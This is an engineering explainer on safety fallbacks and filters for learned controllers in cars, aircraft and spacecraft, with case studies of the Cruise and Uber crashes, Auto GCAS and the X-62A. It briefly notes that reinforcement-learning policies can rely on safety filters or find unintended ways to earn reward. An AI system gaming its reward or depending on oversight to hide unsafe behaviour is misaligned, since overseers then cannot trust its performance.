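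Phan and colleagues used this time to retrain the network, penalizing it heavily for commands that the decision module would have rejected. They then compared the original and retrained networks from the same 1,000 starting points, ending a run whenever the network issued an unrecoverable command. Runs that ended this way fell from 100 to 8, and runs that reached the target rose from 865 to 970. The obstacles were in the same places throughout training and testing, so these figures are weak evidence of how the rover would perform on unfamiliar ground.

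A latched system keeps the fallback in control until a separate release condition holds, even if the original danger has passed. Hobbs and colleagues list possible conditions such as a fixed time, a particular configuration of the machine, or a decision by a human operator. Latching makes sense when the trip suggests that the learned controller is faulty. If the controller sent a dangerous command because of corrupted memory, its next few commands may look normal even though the fault remains. But if the cause was a gust of wind, a latch that needs an operator to release it can end a mission unnecessarily.

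### The jolt at handover

A switch can also make the actuator command jump. If the learned controller is accelerating a car at 3 m/s² and the fallback immediately brakes at 8 m/s², the acceleration changes by 11 m/s² in one control step. The designer can spread the change over half a second, but at 12 m/s this increases the stopping distance from 9 m to about 13 m. The simulation in the decision module must include the smoother transition, or the module would accept commands that leave too little room to stop.

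A fallback controller's integral term can also wind up while the learned controller is active, because the fallback's output has no effect then. Engineers avoid this by setting the integral term so that the fallback's first command matches the last executed one. If that command was 40 and the fallback's other terms add up to 10, they set the integral term to 30. This method is appropriate only when the last command was safe to continue.

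Hobbs and colleagues also mention blending the two controllers' commands as the machine approaches the boundary. This is smoother than switching, but the blended command can be unsafe even when both original commands are safe. If the learned controller steers left around a post and the fallback steers right, the average of the two commands sends the machine straight into the post.

### Recovery deadlines for controllers that adapt

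A latch can trip too early when the learned controller is able to recover by itself. In *Reliability-Asymmetric Spacecraft Autonomy*, Shojaei (2026) simulated a spacecraft with a controller that infers actuator faults while it operates. If a fault reverses an actuator's direction, the controller's first commands make the error worse, but it then identifies the change and corrects for it. It recovered from 97.8% of these reversals, while a proportional-derivative controller with no knowledge of the fault recovered from none. Switching to a conventional controller would therefore have been a mistake, and Shojaei found that a latching safe hold could suppress even a capable controller.

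Shojaei's remedy is a recovery deadline, calculated with a statistical method called split conformal prediction. In its basic form, engineers record how long recovery takes in n calibration runs, sort the times, and set the deadline at the ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉-th shortest, where α is the share of late recoveries they will accept. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the deadline is the 95th shortest time. If the learned controller has not recovered by then, the system switches to the fallback controller. The deadline kept the learned controller 94.5% autonomous, by Shojaei's measure, and still caught cases in which it did not recover.

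The method guarantees that at least 95% of new recoveries will finish in time, but only if the new cases are exchangeable with the calibration runs. In practice, the faults in operation must come from the same distribution as those in calibration. A new kind of fault breaks this assumption. For faults beyond the range covered in training, even a retrained controller recovered in only 57% to 67% of cases. The guarantee is also an average over all faults, so recovery from a rare type of fault may be late much more than 5% of the time.

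The deadline limits how often the system interrupts a recovery that would have succeeded, but it does not limit what happens to the spacecraft during the wait. A spacecraft turning slowly in empty space can often wait safely, but one drifting towards a space station needs a separate check that can override the deadline.

### What makes a good fallback

Engineers must be able to verify the fallback without relying on the learned controller. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If both controllers run on the same computer and its operating system freezes, neither can act. Running the fallback on a separate processor removes this shared failure, provided the decision module and the switch do not depend on the frozen computer either.

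A good fallback also needs little computation and few sensors. A car can brake in a straight line using little more than wheel speeds, but to stop at the side of the road it must locate the lane and other traffic. If a camera failure triggers the switch, a fallback that needs the same camera will not work.

Finally, the fallback should be able to recover from as many states as possible, because a weak fallback forces the decision module to intervene early even if the learned controller is excellent. *Safe Controller Synthesis using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* (2026) also requires the fallback to bring the machine back into the main controller's operating region by a fixed deadline, without leaving a larger safe region on the way.

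These requirements conflict, because a fallback that can do more usually needs more sensors and a longer proof. The main options differ as follows:

| Fallback | What it needs | Where it works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idling | No actuator commands | A satellite that can tumble without losing power | A walking robot, which falls over |
| Braking to a stop | Brakes and enough grip | A car with a clear road, many robot arms | A fixed-wing aircraft, a car on a railway crossing |
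| Holding position or circling | A position estimate and energy | A quadrotor, an aircraft in a holding pattern | A quadrotor with an almost empty battery |
| Safe mode | Power, basic attitude control and a link to operators | A satellite in a stable orbit | A spacecraft in the middle of a landing |
| Finishing the task with a classical controller | Most of the normal sensors and actuators | A jet engine that must keep running | Any machine whose shared sensors have failed |

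Stopping is safe if the machine can stay at rest without further control and nothing else is likely to hit it. A robot arm bolted to the floor often meets both conditions, although an arm that is pressing someone against a table should not freeze in place. A quadrotor does not meet the first condition, because it has to keep powering and controlling its rotors to hover. A car needs no energy to stand still, but if it stops in a motorway lane, the drivers behind could hit it.

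InnoCube could idle because it produced enough power while tumbling. A satellite whose only solar panel must face the Sun needs a safe mode that turns the panel towards the Sun and keeps it there. Near another spacecraft, even a stationary position may be the wrong target. Hobbs and colleagues describe a simulated spacecraft whose fallback plans a path to a natural orbit around its neighbour. Once on that orbit, the spacecraft can idle. With their parameters, it would circle the neighbour about once every 102 minutes without using its thrusters.

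Sometimes the fallback cannot undo what the learned controller has already done. In Phan and colleagues' simulation of an artificial pancreas, a network controls an insulin pump and the fallback switches the pump off. Switching it off does not remove insulin already delivered, so the decision module has to predict the effect of each dose and switch to the fallback before blood sugar falls too low. The team deliberately undertrained the network, then retrained it during the first 400 runs. The fallback took over in 250 of those runs and in none of the remaining 9,600.

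### Automatic ground collision avoidance on the F-16

The US Air Force's best-known fallback, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), guards against failures by human pilots. It saved the unconscious student pilot over Arizona described in the first section. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* traces the system to almost three decades of research by the company, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), and dates the start of its flight tests to 2009.

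The system uses GPS and a digital terrain map. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5 g. If that path touches the terrain profile plus a safety buffer, the system carries out the manoeuvre. It holds the manoeuvre until the aircraft is clear of the terrain and then returns control to the pilot, so the switch is a temporary latch.

The F-16 version has only this one manoeuvre. Hobbs and colleagues explain that developers can verify a fixed manoeuvre in advance and that pilots trusted this one because it matched their training. A pull-up suits a powerful fighter, but an aircraft that climbs poorly may have to turn away from a mountain instead. Experimental versions for small drones and cargo aircraft therefore evaluate three or more manoeuvres.

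The developers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. The first requirement means that the system may not put the aircraft into an uncontrollable state and that the pilot can interrupt it. The system does not activate during aerial refuelling, at very low speed, at an excessive angle of attack, or when a subsystem it depends on has failed. If it activated with a faulty navigation system, for example, it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Staying inactive leaves the pilot without protection during the failure, but the developers considered this less dangerous than a wrong manoeuvre.

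The second requirement keeps the system inactive during landings, when the aircraft is supposed to approach the ground. Pilots can also turn the system off or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low-level flying.

To decide how late the system should act, the developers ran a study in 1995 in which pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and began an aggressive recovery when they felt they had to. The developers concluded that an automatic recovery is not a nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In a 30-degree dive at 400 knots, an aircraft loses about 150 m of altitude in that time. An alert pilot would normally have pulled up already, so the system should act only when the pilot is unconscious, disoriented or distracted.

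False interventions matter so much because pilots can turn the system off. One pilot told researchers that a single false fly-up would probably lead pilots to do so, which would leave them without protection. Hobbs and colleagues contrast this with lift doors, where designers accept many unnecessary reopenings because a door closing on a person is much worse than a delay.

According to Air Combat Command, the development tests covered 103 flights and 1,670 automatic fly-ups without a failure. If the fly-ups were independent and representative, the failure rate would be below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. But test pilots provoked these fly-ups, so the tests give little evidence of how often the system acts unnecessarily in ordinary flying.

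The system's service record is also convincing. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page, credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. The page attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to controlled flight into terrain, in which a working aircraft hits the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Unlike the saves, which are individual incidents, the 98% figure is a projection, and AFRL helped to develop the system. The F-35 has also carried the system since 2019.

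Auto GCAS works under unusually favourable conditions. The terrain does not move, engineers know the aircraft's dynamics well, and climbing away from the ground usually leaves the pilot with time and space. Few fallbacks for cars have these advantages.

### The Cruise robotaxi in October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet, at around 7 mph, before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

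In January 2024, Cruise published a report it had commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, together with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the car's software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had lost track of the pedestrian, although a side camera showed her legs. The car was designed to clear the lane after a minor collision, so it carried out the pullover as intended, but in the wrong situation.

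Pulling over was a sensible goal, because a car parked at the kerb is normally safer than one standing in a traffic lane, but the manoeuvre itself was dangerous. The Simplex rule requires the whole predicted path to be safe, but a simulation can include only the people and objects in the software's model of the scene. Auto GCAS avoids some of this risk by staying inactive when a supporting subsystem reports a failure. The robotaxi's software received no comparable warning that its model of the collision was wrong.

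The car was already stationary after the impact, and staying there would have prevented the dragging. A car that stays in its lane may be hit by another vehicle or block an ambulance. But after a collision with a person whom the software can no longer locate, those risks are much easier to accept than the risk of moving. In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 vehicles, and its filing with the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, described a software change that would keep the car stationary after a collision like this one.

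## Handing control to a person

The Cruise robotaxi's software misread the collision, and nobody was in the driving seat. A driver would probably have realised that the car had hit someone and kept it still. But a driver can help only if there is enough time to notice the problem, understand it and act.

### The time budget

A takeover has six steps: detection of the problem, an alert, a return to awareness, a decision, an action and the machine's recovery. Awareness here means knowing what the machine is doing and what is around it. Together the steps must take less time than the machine needs to reach the hazard if it continues unchanged:

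t_detect + t_alert + t_aware + t_decide + t_act + t_recover < t_hazard

Suppose a car drives at 30 m/s towards a lorry that has stopped in its lane, and the lorry comes within sensor range at 200 m. With a braking deceleration of 6 m/s², the car needs 75 m to stop, so it must start braking within the first 125 m, which it covers in 4.2 seconds. If detection and the alert take 0.7 seconds, the driver has about 3.5 seconds to look up, understand the situation, decide and press the pedal. A driver who needs 5 seconds hits the lorry at more than 23 m/s.

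Engineers can give the driver more time to take over by lowering the car's speed or using longer-range sensors. They can also let the car start braking while the driver is still looking up, so that avoiding the crash no longer depends on the driver.

### Three roles for the person

Which steps in a handover take longest depends on what the person was doing before the problem arose. In an F-16 with automatic ground collision avoidance, the pilot flies continuously, so they already have their hands on the controls and normally know what the aircraft is doing.

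A supervisor watches a learned controller and can disconnect it. The supervisor may also have to detect the controller's mistakes, because a controller that has misinterpreted its surroundings will not raise an alert. Detection then depends on the supervisor paying attention and judging whether an unusual manoeuvre is dangerous.

Some people, such as InnoCube's operators or a driver who is allowed to read while the car drives itself on the motorway, are called only after a safety check trips. They get a clear alert but have to work out what is happening from scratch, so the machine has to stay safe by itself until they are ready.

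### Measured takeover times in driving

Most measurements of takeover time come from driving simulators. An automated system drives while the participant watches the road, reads or plays a game. Researchers measure the time from a takeover alert until the participant steers or brakes.

*Determinants of Take-Over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments and found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds. The averages for different experimental conditions ranged from 0.7 to nearly 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. Drivers took longer when holding a phone or other device, or when doing a visual task. They were faster in urgent situations and after an earlier takeover in the same experiment.

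An average of 2.72 seconds would fit into the 3.5 seconds of the lorry example, but a safe design also has to allow for slow drivers. Individual times vary more than group averages, and Zhang and colleagues found that they vary more when the mean is higher. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over in a simulator when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers without another task and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been reading. Individual times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. Some of these drivers would surely have hurried if they had seen a lorry ahead, but an average from emergency experiments is still not a reliable estimate of how long a driver may take when the danger is not obvious.

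Drivers who respond quickly to a takeover warning can still respond badly. When Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) shortened the warning from 7 to 5 seconds in *"Take Over!" How Long Does It Take to Get the Driver Back into the Loop?*, drivers reacted sooner but braked more and checked their mirrors less. In a later meta-analysis of 51 experiments, Weaver and DeLucia (2022) found only weak evidence that shorter warnings make takeovers worse. They found clearer evidence that doing another task makes takeovers worse, especially if the task uses the eyes and hands, as driving does.

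A takeover continues after the person first touches the controls. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to Manual* that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds after a handover to stabilise their steering. A study that measures takeover time only up to the first movement of the wheel misses most of this period.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's constant attention. After such a car asks the driver to take over, it must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins to bring itself to a stop, to allow for drivers who respond slowly. If a collision is imminent, the car must brake or swerve without waiting for the driver.

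### Why supervision makes takeover harder

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why good automation can leave people badly prepared to take over from it. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where designers automated as much as they could and left operators to monitor the process and step in when something went wrong.

People are poorly suited to both monitoring automation and taking over from it. Bainbridge cited wartime vigilance research that found even a motivated person cannot stay attentive to a display on which almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Manual skill also fades without practice, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may handle the controls like a beginner. The rare takeover is also likely to be harder than ordinary manual work, because it happens when the automation has reached its limits.

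Operators also lose track of the current situation. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants arrived a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. A supervisor who must take over in an emergency gets no such preparation. The automation may also have hidden the problem by compensating for it. If an autopilot applies more and more rudder to offset a failing engine, the aircraft flies straight until the rudder reaches its limit, and the pilot then takes over an aircraft that is about to swing sideways.

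Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automation, which people rarely have to correct, may need the largest investment in operator training. This conflicts with the usual business case for automation, which is that it reduces spending on operators.

Making supervisors look at the road does not ensure that they will intervene. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor, Tivesten and colleagues had 76 people supervise a highly reliable driving system on a test track for about 30 minutes. Then the car ahead moved aside to reveal a stationary object, and the system did not react. Twenty-one participants crashed into the object although they were looking at it. The researchers' explanation is that these drivers detected the object but expected the car to deal with it, and so did not decide to act.

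### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car, a modified Volvo, was under automated control with one operator in the driving seat. The NTSB reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

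The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 44 mph. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was steadily crossing the road. It was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

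The software detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact but held back its response for one second. Uber had added this delay, called action suppression, because false alarms could otherwise make the car brake hard or swerve unnecessarily. During the delay, the software was supposed to check the hazard, or the operator was supposed to take over. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision when the delay ended, the car would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact.

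The car was travelling at 43 mph when the delay began, about 22 m from Herzberg. If it had immediately braked at 7 m/s², the system's maximum, it would have needed about 26 m to stop. It would still have hit her if she had been in the same place, but at around 17 mph instead of 39. This estimate assumes that the brakes reach full force at once.

Uber relied on the operator to cover this gap, but she was looking at her phone. According to the NTSB, she looked back at the road about one second before impact and took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before it. She started braking only after the collision. The alert left 0.2 seconds, too little for even an attentive driver to do much, but an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg earlier and would not have needed it.

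Uber had also switched off the Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's self-driving system was driving. In Volvo's simulations of 20 variations of Herzberg's movement, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Although the manufacturer ran these simulations itself, they suggest that a simple automatic brake would have been more useful here than a human supervisor.

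The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against their complacency as contributing factors. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew from two operators to one. Managers could review video of the operators but rarely did.

### Learned controllers in the X-62A

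The US Air Force's X-62A VISTA is a modified two-seat F-16 that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. Its safety pilots can disconnect a learned controller, but the aircraft also has automatic protection that works without their intervention.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and the Air Force Test Pilot School used the X-62A in a programme called Air Combat Evolution. According to The Aviationist, learned controllers from this programme and from the Air Force Research Laboratory made 12 flights against simulated opponents between 1 and 16 December 2022. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports that the DARPA programme made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, and that the team reprogrammed the controllers almost daily. That month the X-62A flew mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. The team began with defensive manoeuvres,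 went on to offensive ones and finished with nose-to-nose engagements.

The Air Current describes a protection system that was proven in the late 1990s, decades before the controllers it now protects against. The system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a safety trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to a safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, said that after a trip things "still look like they're going bad initially" and then slowly improve. Safety pilots therefore also have to learn when not to grab the controls.

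Gray, describing his own programme, told the outlet that every test flight had counted as low risk, meaning no riskier than normal flying in an F-16. James Valpiani, the school's commandant, was also describing his own programme when he told Prince, in *The AI Test Force*, that the X-62A can test immature software that may perform poorly without ever really putting the aircraft or crew at risk.

The best-known claim about the programme is that the pilots never used the safety switch. It comes from Kohler's official Air Force account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024), and covers only the dogfights. Ryan Hefron, DARPA's programme manager, says in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* that the pilots never had to take control away from the AI in the earlier flights either.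 The magazine places 21 missions before the dogfights, while Kohler seems to give 21 as the total, so it is unclear whether that number includes the dogfights.

Both statements describe only what the pilots did, so a flight in which nobody touched the switch could still have included several automatic trips. Neither Kohler nor Hefron reports how many trips occurred. Even if the controllers flew all 21 flights with no takeover of any kind, the true takeover rate could be as high as about 13% per flight at 95% confidence.

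The pilots also had complaints that did not lead them to disconnect a controller. According to Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, written by one of the developers, they found its controller too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. They suggested limiting the closing speed based on distance, and engineers built that limit into the training.

### Two thousand feet at 1,200 miles per hour

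The dogfights show how little time there can be for a handover. Maryann Karlen, the school's deputy commandant, said the aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 mph in the nose-to-nose engagements. If 1,200 mph (1,760 feet per second) was the closing speed, they would have covered that distance in about 1.1 seconds.

Karlen did not say whether 1,200 mph was the closing speed or the speed of each aircraft, and Kohler repeats the figure without explaining it. Air & Space Forces Magazine treats it as the speed of one aircraft, writing that the X-62A flew at Mach 2. A combined speed is much more likely. An aircraft in a level 5 g turn needs a radius of about 6 km at 1,200 mph but only 1.5 km at 600 mph, so pilots do not dogfight at the higher speed. When the X-62A flew with Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall in May 2024, it reached more than 550 mph and passed within 1,000 feet of a crewed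 F-16, according to the Associated Press account carried by Fortune (2024). Two aircraft meeting head-on at that speed would close at more than 1,100 mph, which also fits a combined figure.

The 2,000 feet may also have been how far apart the aircraft were when they passed each other, in which case they were never 1.1 seconds from a collision. Even so, 1.1 seconds is a fair measure of how long a pilot would have if the learned controller suddenly turned towards the other aircraft at that distance.

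Suppose two aircraft are approaching head-on, 2,000 feet apart, and one of them can accelerate sideways at 5 g as soon as it gets the command. An automatic system that reacts within 0.1 seconds can move it about 26 m off its path before they meet. An alert pilot who needs 0.8 seconds to react can move it less than 3 m, and an F-16 is about 10 m wide. In reality the aircraft has to roll first, which leaves less time to move off the path in both cases.

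At this range a human takeover can't be the main protection. The automatic system has to act first, at a greater distance, while there is still room for the whole manoeuvre. The pilot takes over once the aircraft is stable, when a few seconds of confusion no longer matter.

### Have Remy and VENOM

In autumn 2025, Test Pilot School students used the X-62A to test learned controllers that evade missiles, in a project called Have Remy. Aerospace America describes about six flights with at least five controllers, all against simulated missiles. The two-person crew took off manually, chose a controller and a scenario on a tablet and pressed "go". The crew took back control when the aircraft had dodged the missile or been hit, or when the controller exceeded safety parameters.

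Most of the manoeuvres looked familiar to the pilots. In one case, the crew expected a left turn with a normal bank and pull, but the controller banked right and pushed the nose down, which lifted them out of their seats. A supervisor has very little time to decide whether such a manoeuvre is a fault or an unusual solution. Automatic limits don't require this decision because they depend only on the aircraft's state.

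Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and calls the project the first in which the company's AI directly controlled the X-62A. Autonomy Global's *Burning Down the Miracles*, based on a company briefing, adds that the controllers pulled just under 6 g without requiring pilot intervention. Crews routinely took over after each run, but the claim can still be true of the manoeuvres themselves. Neither account reports how often a run ended because the controller exceeded a safety parameter.

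The X-62A later completed 27 AI-controlled intercepts of a crewed T-38 jet in eight flights, in tests that ended in April 2026, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*. The Air Force has also begun moving the technology to ordinary F-16s in a programme called VENOM. The modified aircraft began flying in June 2026, and a learned controller flew one in July, according to *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026) from DVIDS, the US military's media service.

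DARPA (2026) announced on 16 July that a pilot on board monitors the VENOM controller and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control. The equipment connects to the aircraft's flight controls without changes to its core software. The switch makes the action step of a takeover very short, but it does not help the pilot notice or understand a problem. DARPA did not mention automatic trips like those of the X-62A, but VENOM may still have them.

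### Remote operators

When the operator is remote, the communication delay counts twice, because the picture is already old when it reaches the operator and the command takes time to travel back. A signal relayed by a geostationary satellite takes about 0.24 seconds each way, so a drone flying at 100 m/s covers at least 48 m in addition to the distance it covers while the operator reacts. Video compression and processing add further delay. If the link fails, nobody can take over, so the machine needs a fallback that works without a person.

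In space, signal delay can make human takeover impossible. A radio signal takes about 1.3 seconds to travel between Earth and the Moon, so an operator on Earth who needs 2 seconds to react can stop a lunar rover about 4.6 seconds after its camera records an obstacle. At 0.1 m/s, the rover travels less than half a metre in that time, which is often acceptable. When NASA's Perseverance rover landed on Mars in February 2021, its descent took about seven minutes, but its signals took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth, so it was on the ground before operators learned that it had entered the atmosphere.

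Remote operators also see only what the machine transmits, which can delay them more than the radio link does. Bowers and Thomas (2024) examined this problem in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, a study of the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft that learned controllers first flew in July 2023. The remote pilot could disable the learned controller at any time but had no direct indication of its status or actions. The display showed whether "autonomy mode" was on, but the learned controller was not always in control in that mode. A pilot who believes the controller is flying may wait for it to correct a problem it cannot correct.

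A training example based on the Navy's X-47B drone shows how incomplete feedback can use up the time an operator has to take over. The aircraft is low on fuel and approaching to land. Its software infers from its sideways drift at altitude that the crosswind is too strong, and breaks off the landing. The operator has a report that the wind on the ground is fine and has received a landing confirmation that did not account for the crosswind, so the operator expects the aircraft to land and does not order it to. After the aborted approach, the operator may request another landing, which the software will abort for the same reason while the fuel runs down.

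For the XQ-58A, Bowers and Thomas recommended a display that showed unambiguously whether the learned controller was active. The aircraft's automation already made the handover easier after a trip by levelling the wings, bringing the pitch to zero and holding the current speed before it gave control to the remote pilot.

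## How limits and filters affect training and performance

Limits, filters and fallback controllers change the effects of a learned controller's commands, so a policy trained without them has learned to expect different effects. For example, a network might learn in simulation to approach a wall fast and brake late. A filter with a large buffer slows the car much earlier, so the car moves slowly through positions that the network passed only at high speed in training. A rate limit also delays braking, which took effect immediately in training. If the network responds to the slow approach by requesting more throttle, the filter overrides it at every control step.

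Engineers can instead train the policy with the limits or the filter in place, as InnoCube's team did when it retrained its network. The policy then learns the effects of the corrected commands. But it may never learn to avoid danger by itself, because the filter always does this.

### Measuring dependence on a filter

Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, compared the two approaches by training 880 policies and testing each with and without a filter. In their docking task, a simulated spacecraft starts at rest 100 to 150 m from another and must come within 20 m of it at less than 0.2 m/s. The speed limit is about 0.4 m/s at 100 m and falls as the spacecraft gets closer.

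The table shows results for the two-dimensional version of the task with a barrier-function filter. Each row averages ten policies trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common algorithm that learns only from commands its current policy has just chosen. The percentages of steps are calculated from the published averages. The correction sizes can be compared with the thrusters' maximum output of 1 unit on each axis.

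| Training | Docked, filter on | Docked, filter off | Steps corrected, filter on | Average correction | Steps in violation, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, no penalty | 61% | 37% | 65% | 0.98 | 44% |
| No filter, penalty for violations | 68% | 69% | 17% | 0.24 | 0.2% |
| Filter, no penalty | 96% | 23% | 88% | 0.91 | 92% |
| Filter, penalty for interventions | 93% | 80% | 39% | 0.27 | 39% |
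| Filter, executed command recorded | 0% | 0% | 100% | 9.8 | 99% |

The policies trained behind the filter with no penalty for interventions had the highest success rate with the filter, but their success rate fell sharply without it. They relied on the filter to slow the spacecraft down, as the intervention rate of 88% suggested. Penalizing interventions raised success without the filter to 80%, but these policies still broke a safety constraint on 39% of steps. Measuring only task success would have missed most of this dependence.

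The policies trained with a penalty for violations and no filter performed almost equally well in both tests. The filter corrected 17% of their steps, but they violated a constraint on only 0.2% of steps without it, so most of the corrections were probably false interventions.

Policies trained with a filter do not always come to depend on it. With a filter that switches to a backup controller according to an explicit formula, policies trained with the intervention penalty docked in 88% of attempts with the filter and 89% without it, and violated a constraint on about one step per attempt. Dependence also varied between training runs that differed only in their random seed. Hamilton and colleagues recommend penalising violations without a filter where violations during training are safe, as in simulation, and combining a filter with a penalty where they are not. The docking evidence for these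 conclusions comes from PPO. The other algorithm they tried, soft actor-critic (SAC), rarely docked under any training method, partly because the rewards had been tuned for PPO.

Evaluations should also measure violations that occur with the filter on. The policies in the third row averaged a score of −18.8 with the filter on. Only the penalty for excessive speed could lower the score that far, so the spacecraft must have exceeded the speed limit despite the filter.

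A poor filter can also make a good policy fail. In the three-dimensional task, policies trained with a penalty for violations docked in 80% of attempts without a filter, but in only 3% with a barrier-function filter that simulated a backup manoeuvre. This filter corrected the policy's action at every step. Policies trained with the filter active did no better, so the filter itself was probably the problem.

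Designers sometimes want a policy to rely on its protection. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy chooses both a command and how long to wait before the next one. It needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode without run-time assurance as with it. A reward that encouraged stability could not produce the same effect. The long waits are acceptable only while the protection works.

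### When different requests produce the same command

Suppose a limiter caps a car's acceleration at 3 m/s². If the controller requests 5 or 30 m/s², the limiter reduces either request to 3, so the car moves identically and the reward is the same. The controller therefore can't learn from the reward that a request for 5 is closer to acceptable than one for 30.

Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, explain how this affects algorithms that train a second network, the critic, to estimate the value of each command. The critic receives different requests with identical outcomes, so its estimates say less about which request is better. Some algorithms also use the critic's slope to decide how to change the policy. By the chain rule, the slope for a request u_req is

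dV/du_req = dV/du_exec × du_exec/du_req

where V is the estimated value and u_exec the executed command. Above the cap, the second factor is zero, so the policy receives no correction at all.

A filter that substitutes a fallback command removes the whole signal, while one that picks the closest safe command removes only part of it. In the earlier rover example, with the constraint 0.8u_x + 0.6u_y ≤ 0.2, the closest-command filter changes requests of (1, 0) and (1.8, 0.6) to the same command, (0.52, −0.36). The difference between the requests is lost because it is perpendicular to the constraint boundary. A difference parallel to the boundary would pass through unchanged.

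One remedy is to record the executed command in the training data instead of the requested one, so that each reward is paired with the command that produced it. This suits algorithms such as SAC, which can learn from commands the current policy did not choose, whereas PPO assumes the policy chose them. Hamilton and colleagues recorded executed commands in a pendulum task, then tested the policies without the filter. SAC policies kept the pendulum up for all 200 steps, but PPO policies did so for only 65 on average. In the docking table, PPO policies trained this way requested far more thrust than the thrusters could deliver.

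A second remedy keeps the requested command in the data and deducts a penalty for each correction. A fixed penalty distinguishes an acceptable request of 3 m/s² from a request of 5, but it deducts the same amount whether a request of 5 or 30 is corrected to 3. A proportional penalty of 0.1 per m/s² of correction deducts 0.2 for the request of 5 and 2.7 for the request of 30. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues tested four ways of recording corrections and found that even a fixed penalty gave the highest rewards and the fewest interventions. They warn that other tasks may need more careful tuning, because a policy can find unintended ways to earn the reward.

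Designers can also build the limit into the network. If its last step is 3·tanh(z), the output stays between −3 and 3 for any z, and different values of z always give different commands. But at z = 3 the slope is about 1% of its maximum, so learning is very slow near the limit.

For a limit that changes with the state, Krasowski and colleagues rescale the full range of commands to fit the safe range. If a car can steer up to 30 degrees either way but only 10 is safe, a request of 30 becomes 10 and a request of 15 becomes 5. A request of 9 also becomes 3, even though it was already safe. Their formula requires both ranges to have the same centre, so it doesn't work for a car facing a wall, where only braking is safe.

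Cao and colleagues make the intervention itself differentiable. Their method, AutoSafe, executes

u_exec = (1 − λ)u_req + λu_safe

where u_safe comes from a conventional controller and λ rises from 0 to 1 as the risk increases. At λ = 0.75, a quarter of the learning signal still reaches the policy, and the random variation that the policy uses for exploration also shrinks to a quarter. The team, which includes Lui Sha of the Simplex architecture, trained a policy this way on a physical cart that balances a pole. Since a blend of two safe commands can be unsafe, they derive λ from a limit on the probability of a violation. That derivation relies on approximations, so it is weaker than a proof that every executed command is safe.

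### Replacing, projecting and masking commands

Krasowski and colleagues divide filters for reinforcement learning into three types. Replacement swaps an unsafe command for a safe one, either chosen at random or taken from a fallback controller. Projection picks the safe command closest to the one requested, as the quadratic program described earlier does. Masking lets the policy choose only among safe commands. If a policy would accelerate, hold speed or brake with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and accelerating is unsafe, masking changes these to 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

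One study compared three filtering methods on a pendulum and on a simulated quadrotor that had to hover at a fixed point despite disturbances. All three used the same set of provably safe states, and the tests covered five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. No filtered policy violated a constraint during training, but unfiltered policies still violated constraints after their performance had levelled off.

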